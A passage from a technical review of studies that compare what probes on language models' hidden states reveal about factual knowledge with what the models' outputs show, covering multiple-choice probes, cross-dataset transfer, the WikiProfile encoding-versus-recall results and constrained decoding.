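Listing the options in the prompt should prevent failures like the one on the reversed Oasis question. The true-answer probe in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* reads the hidden state at the end of a prompt that lists them. Park, Pyun and Jo tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one that spread the model's choices most evenly across the options.

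| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Probe's lead (points) | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Probe's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 72.3% | −0.3 | 75.7% | 0.0 |
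| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ (age stereotypes) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |

On the first five sets, which test knowledge, the probe hardly improved on the model's own choice, even though the models made enough errors to leave room for improvement. Llama got 45% of the science and engineering questions wrong, and the probe reduced that by 0.2 percentage points.

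The large leads are on a different type of question. In the BBQ sets, which test for social bias, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions. Llama chose that option 13% to 27% of the time, and the probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. A probe trained on BBQ's labels can learn that the cautious option is often right, which is a fact about the test rather than the people in the questions. Something similar may happen with TruthfulQA, where the tempting answer is often false.

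The near-zero results also have a weakness, because their probe might miss information that the probe in *Inside-Out* would find. It reads a single hidden state for the whole prompt and has to identify which position holds the right answer, whereas the *Inside-Out* probe gets a separate hidden state for each candidate.

On TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues also tested larger models. The probe was more accurate than the model by 22 points for Qwen3-4B (78.7% against 56.5%) and 14 points for Qwen3-14B (85.8% against 71.6%). The gap was smaller in the larger model, but in both it equals about half of the model's error rate. They also built a method that adjusts the hidden states so that the model's choice follows the probe. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy to 77.7%, and they report that it still helped at 32 billion parameters.

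### Probes on unfamiliar questions

Orgad and colleagues found that their error-detecting probes failed to generalise across datasets, and concluded that models encode truthfulness in several ways. If hidden states had one general marker of truth, a probe trained on one set of questions should work on others. Park and colleagues also found limited transfer between most of their datasets, with some success between tasks that draw on similar skills. For example, a probe trained on TruthfulQA was somewhat useful on BBQ.

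Networks can transfer poorly even from one quiz website to another. In their trivia test, Servedio and colleagues trained networks on 13 of 14 sites and tested them on the one left out. Llama 2 7B's networks averaged 59% at the best layer, ranging from 54% to 65% depending on the site, and OPT-6.7b's did about as well, at 58%. Choosing a better cut-off on separate data didn't help, and two other question sets gave similar results.

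Much of the apparent conflict with *Inside-Out* comes from the difference in measures. Servedio and colleagues used about equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each question, so a network that detected only how easy a question was would have scored about 50%. They also discarded answers of fewer than five tokens, which removes many bare names. A probe that Gekhman and colleagues tested on single answers, half of them correct, also scored only 64%. As in the Volvo example, a probe can classify single answers poorly and still rank them well.

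The hidden states may still contain the knowledge when a probe transfers poorly, since a probe trained on the new questions might find it. But poor transfer limits what we can infer about one kind of question from a gap measured on another. For instance, the probe's lead on spouses and record labels in *Inside-Out* doesn't show how well it would do on battle dates without new training labels.

### Why the results differ

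The table puts the main figures together. The *LUMOS* rows use the prompt with five examples.

| Study and questions | Model size | Candidates | Hidden states | Outputs | Why it isn't K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues, TriviaQA | 7B | 30 samples | 71% | 67% | Counts only the top choice |
| *LUMOS*, common entities | 7B, 13B, 32B | 4 options | 91%, 91%, 93% | 89%, 86%, 92% | Counts only the top choice |
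| *LUMOS*, rare entities | 7B, 13B, 32B | 4 options | 76%, 77%, 79% | 63%, 64%, 68% | Counts only the top choice |
| Ruscio and Thompson, PopQA | 1B–8B | Gold token and up to 8 others | 27–31% of failures readable | 0%, by selection | Leaves out successes |
| Rana, wrong answers | 1B–9B | 10–24 answers | AUC 0.75–0.82 | AUC 0.77–0.82 | Compares questions, not candidates |
| Park and colleagues, knowledge sets | 7B, 8B | 3 or 4 options | 0.6 points below outputs to 3.4 above | 55–91% | Counts only the top choice |
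| Park and colleagues, TruthfulQA | 4B–14B | 4 options | 70–86% | 41–72% | Counts only the top choice |
| Servedio and colleagues, TriviaQA | About 7B | Up to 10 samples | 58–59% | None (guessing gives 50%) | Judges answers singly |

How rare the facts are probably matters most for entity questions. *LUMOS* is the only one of these studies to compare common and rare entities with the same models and methods, and its classifier leads by 12 or 13 points on rare entities and one to six on common ones. *Inside-Out* has many obscure subjects, so its large gap is compatible with the almost nonexistent gap on MMLU. However, the results for events after training suggest that a classifier's lead on rare facts may not all come from knowledge.

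The strength of the output score matters almost as much. Five worked examples cut the 7B model's gap on rare entities from 22 points to 12, and in Rana's study the hidden states had a clear advantage over confidence but none over output rank. Park and colleagues used a well-chosen prompt that listed every answer option and found almost no gap on knowledge questions. We can't tell how much of this result is due to the prompt and how much to the familiarity of the facts, because their study has no set of rare facts.

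No study varied only the number of candidates, but the earlier calculation for first choices, which treats comparisons as independent, shows why that number matters. Suppose the right answer beats each wrong one with probability 0.95 under a probe and 0.90 under an output score. The relative gap in K is then 6% for any number of candidates. With three wrong answers, the probe's first choice is right 86% of the time and the output score's 73%, a relative gap of 18%. With 29 wrong answers, the figures are 23% and 5%, a relative gap of about 380%. The effect will be less extreme on real data, but the relative gaps from a four-option test and a list of 30 samples can differ greatly even when the underlying rankings are equally good.

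The effect of model size is the least settled. The largest models in these studies have 32 billion parameters, and in *LUMOS* the trend with size depends on the prompt. Outside researchers generally can't see the hidden states of the largest commercial models, so they have to rely on those models' outputs.

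## Evidence from outputs alone, including the largest models

Most developers of the largest commercial models withhold both the hidden states and the token probabilities needed to compute P(a|q) and P(True), so outsiders cannot calculate either side of the comparison between internal and external knowledge. They can only ask questions in different ways and count the correct replies.

These counts can still lower an estimate of how much knowledge is hidden, because if a new prompt draws out a fact, a probe was not the only way to reach it. But output tests cannot show that a model has hidden knowledge, because they miss any fact that no prompt draws out.

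### One success or four

The main evidence on commercial models comes from WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia that Calderon and colleagues put to 13 models from Google and OpenAI. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each fact has ten questions:

- Two give the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer. In one the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the missing name.
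- Four ask about the fact without the passage. Two of them ask for the bassist, in different wordings, and two name the bassist and ask for the band.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the previous four.

Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, and a judge model graded the replies. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable replies are correct. The researchers call a fact encoded if the model passes either of the two questions that include the passage, and known if it passes all four open questions that don't include it.

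The two rules differ because they support different claims. A model that can supply an obscure name in even one setting has probably stored it. Failing in the other setting is weak evidence against this, since a model may continue a text sensibly without stating the fact. Knowing is a broader claim, because a model that can name the bassist of Love and Money but not the band that Bobby Paterson formed has only part of the fact.

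The researchers tested knowing with and without "thinking", the text a model writes before it replies. They always tested encoding without it, so that a model could not pass by working out the answer. The table gives percentages of all facts, and the last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
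|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%, but without thinking they fail to recall 26% and 34%, respectively. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 25% to 33%, while an August 2026 summary by Calderon and colleagues gives 26% to 34%.) With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recovers 58% of the facts it failed to recall, and GPT-5 recovers 64%. Across all the models trained to think before replying, the range is 40% to 65%.

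Rare facts are the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, only five percentage points less than from the most-visited fifth. But it directly recalls only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts without necessarily getting better at recalling them. Their figures for Gemma 3 can also be read as showing that recall improves with size. The share of encoded facts that the model recalls directly rises from 6% in the 1B model to 24% in the 4B, 37% in the 12B and 47% in the 27B. The larger models still have many recall failures because they encode many more facts.

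### Is hidden knowledge a matter of context?

Calderon and colleagues suspect that apparently hidden knowledge is really recall that depends on context. A model may fail to answer a plain question that resembles nothing in its training text, even though it would give the answer in the middle of the original paragraph.

If this is right, a probe would find little more knowledge in the strongest models, at least on these facts. GPT-5 failed both the encoding and the knowing tests for only 4.0% of facts, and Gemini 3 Pro for 1.6%. The figure for Gemma 3 27B is 23.1%, so it could have much more knowledge that no output reveals.

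However, a passage that stops just short of the answer is an unusual prompt, because only someone who already has the source can write it. A model might complete the passage correctly and still rank wrong answers above the right one when asked a plain question. If it made that mistake under every general-purpose prompt but a probe ranked the answers correctly, the probe would still be useful in practice.

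The passage may also supply clues. The one about the band Love and Money gives the city, the year, the style of music, and the names and instruments of the other members. A model trained on many texts about Glasgow bands could use these details to narrow down the possible bassists, even if it had never learned who played bass in this one. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers. For example, they gave instructions to reject "South Africa" as the missing word when the sentence already places an airline in Johannesburg. But they relied on a model to make this selection, and they did not measure how often a model could guess the remaining answers.

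Gemma 3 1B passed at least one encoding question for 14.3% of facts, so a model of that size cannot be guessing more than about 14% of the answers correctly. GPT-5 would presumably guess better. A cleaner control would use passages about events after a model's training ended, where any correct completion must come from the passage or general knowledge.

The two rules also widen the gap between encoding and knowing. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage. It would pass at least one of two encoding questions 99% of the time and all four knowing questions 66% of the time. The gap would be 33 percentage points, about the size of GPT-5's, even though the passage made no difference.

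Real results are not independent in this way, but the published figures allow a fairer comparison. Both encoding questions ask for the bassist, so the closest match is the two plain questions that also ask for the bassist. GPT-5 passed both for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it failed at least one for 17.1%. Under the full rule, which adds the two reverse questions, it failed at least one for about 35%. So about half of its apparent recall failures depend on including the reverse questions.

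Whether to include them depends on what one wants to measure. A model that cannot name the band when given the bassist has a real limitation, but neither encoding question tests that direction. The researchers left out reverse questions with the passage because the passage often contains the answer.

### What thinking recovers

Thinking is also an output, so facts it brings out do not count as hidden. Calderon and colleagues consider three ways thinking might help. It could make the eight replies more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. It could let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it could help the model retrieve the fact itself, for example by having it write down related details first.

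More varied replies cannot explain the gains in the models trained to think, because thinking also made their correct answers more consistent across the eight attempts. Gemma 3, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, instead answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer correctly nearly every time.

Separating inference from retrieval is harder. The researchers favour retrieval because the facts need no chain of reasoning, and because thinking recovered at most about 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly everything, so the facts they had not encoded are few and probably unusual. GPT-5 has about 100 of them, and many may be so obscure that the model also lacks the background knowledge to infer them. Whether thinking helps through retrieval or inference, the gains are another reason to test a verdict given after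 thinking as an external score.

### Looking further down the list of tokens

Other researchers look at likely tokens that a model didn't output. For example, a model might name Seattle as the capital of Washington State but also give "Olympia" a high probability. In the study mentioned earlier, Tao and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters on questions about general knowledge, films and books. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the *k* most probable tokens include a match for the correct answer.

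For Llama-3-8B on general-knowledge questions about popular subjects, Hits@k is 48.3% when *k* is 5 and 90.5% when *k* is 100. The model's greedy answers to the same questions were right only 9.8% of the time. However, a token counts as a match if it shares any three consecutive letters with the correct answer, so "Boston" would match "Houston". With 100 tokens, many matches are likely to be accidental.

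A second experiment by Tao and colleagues is a better test, because it requires a complete answer. Their prompt allowed the reply "unsure". When a model gave that reply, they removed the uninformative tokens from the top of its list, took the most probable remaining token, and had the model continue from it. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the popular subjects rose from 9.8% to 13.6%. Llama-3-70B gained the most of any model, rising from 11.2% to 23.0%. So some of the "unsure" replies concealed a correct answer, though far fewer than Hits@k suggests.

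In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 500 confident wrong answers from each of two instruct models, each with an average token probability of at least 0.95. For each answer, they found where the first token of the true answer ranked in the whole vocabulary.

| Model | Questions | Median rank | In the top 5 | Below the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 6 | 46% | 8% |
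| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 42 | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 5 | 56% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 16 | 28% | 19% |

The true answer often ranks close to the top for trivia questions and much further down for PopQA, which has more obscure subjects. These ranks may not be typical of all errors, since about nine in ten of Mistral's wrong answers fell below the confidence cut-off. They are also somewhat optimistic, because each is the best rank among several ways of splitting the answer into tokens.

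The same study supports one of Gekhman and colleagues' explanations for hidden knowledge, that post-training concentrates probability on a single answer. Across 22,267 questions, the base version of Mistral-7B made 97 errors at this level of confidence, and the instruct version made 1,366. In the other four pairs of models, the number rose by a factor of 10 to 35. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but much of it remained when the researchers gave both versions plain prompts. This concentration of probability would help explain the never-sampled answers, but it does not by itself account for the gap in K.

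### Why a first token is weaker evidence than a ranking

The first token of the right answer can rank high even when the model does not favour that answer, because other answers may begin with the same token. If "Margherita of Savoy" begins with the token "Mar", so may "Maria", "Marie" and "Margaret", all common names for queens. The token could therefore rank high for almost any question about a king's wife. P(a|q) also depends on every later token, and those tokens distinguish Margherita from the others.

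The model also has to finish the name correctly, and in Ruscio and Thompson's editing experiment it usually did not, even when the correct first token ranked first.

A low rank is ambiguous too. The model may prefer another correct name, such as "Queen Margherita", which starts with a different token. A rank of 42 also doesn't necessarily mean that K is low. If each of the 41 tokens above it began one wrong candidate, and there were 200 wrong candidates, the right answer would outrank the other 159, for a K of about 0.80. This example is artificial, because many of the top tokens are fragments that begin no candidate, but it shows that a first-token rank is weak evidence about K.

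### Allowing only real names

Another approach is to let a model answer only with the name of a real entity. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, limited models to a list of permitted answers for each type of question. For a question about a manufacturer, the list held every entity that a public database lists as a manufacturer. At each step the model could choose only tokens that continued a name on the list.

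The researchers used 19,137 questions, many with several correct answers. They scored the replies by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were correct with the share of all correct answers that the model gave.

| Permitted answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 20.8% | 32.3% |
| Any of 3.6 million entities | 29.1% | 35.8% |
| Entities of the right type | 33.0% | 46.0% |

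For the larger model, the full list of entities accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement. The rest comes from narrowing the list to the right type of answer, which gives the model information it would otherwise have to supply. Some of the improvement also comes from grading, because ordinary replies had to match the database's name exactly, while constrained decoding forces the model to use the database's names. For example, an ordinary reply of "marble" counted as wrong when the database had "Tuckahoe marble".

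These results are good evidence that exact matching on free replies underestimates what models know. They are weaker evidence about the gap in K, because K compares scores only among plausible candidates and *Inside-Out* uses a judge model that accepts other names for the correct answer. Much of what constrained decoding recovers would therefore already count in the external score.

### The comparison that is missing

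No published study appears to have computed K for both a probe and a strong set of external scores on a current large open-weight model. The closest hidden-state results, including those in *LUMOS*, cover models only up to 32 billion parameters. At that size, Ashuach and colleagues find that Qwen3-32B's own states have a significant advantage on two factual datasets where models disagree, and *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* reports a 9.6% gap for the same model on TruthfulQA. Trends among smaller models don't establish whether the gap would persist above that size. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) finds that the gap between probe and output shrinks with size in every model family it compares but doesn't close in any of them, whereas in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* the gap had nearly closed by eight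 billion parameters.

Collecting enough replies is feasible. With 2,000 questions and 200 samples each, as in the Qwen3-32B experiment, researchers would need 400,000 short replies, and Calderon and colleagues collected about 344,000 from each of their models. It is harder to run a very large model on hardware where researchers can save its hidden states. Commercial developers already have that access to their own models and could make the comparison without releasing any parameters.

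A smaller experiment could test the idea that hidden knowledge depends on context. Gemma 3 27B would suit it because the model has open weights and is already in WikiProfile. Researchers could train a probe on its hidden states for plain questions, then find the questions where the probe ranks the right answer above wrong ones that the model prefers. If the model could complete nearly all of these facts in the original passage, the result would strongly support Calderon and colleagues' reading. If many were among the 23% of facts that the model failed to produce with or without the passage, the probe would be detecting something that their output tests miss.
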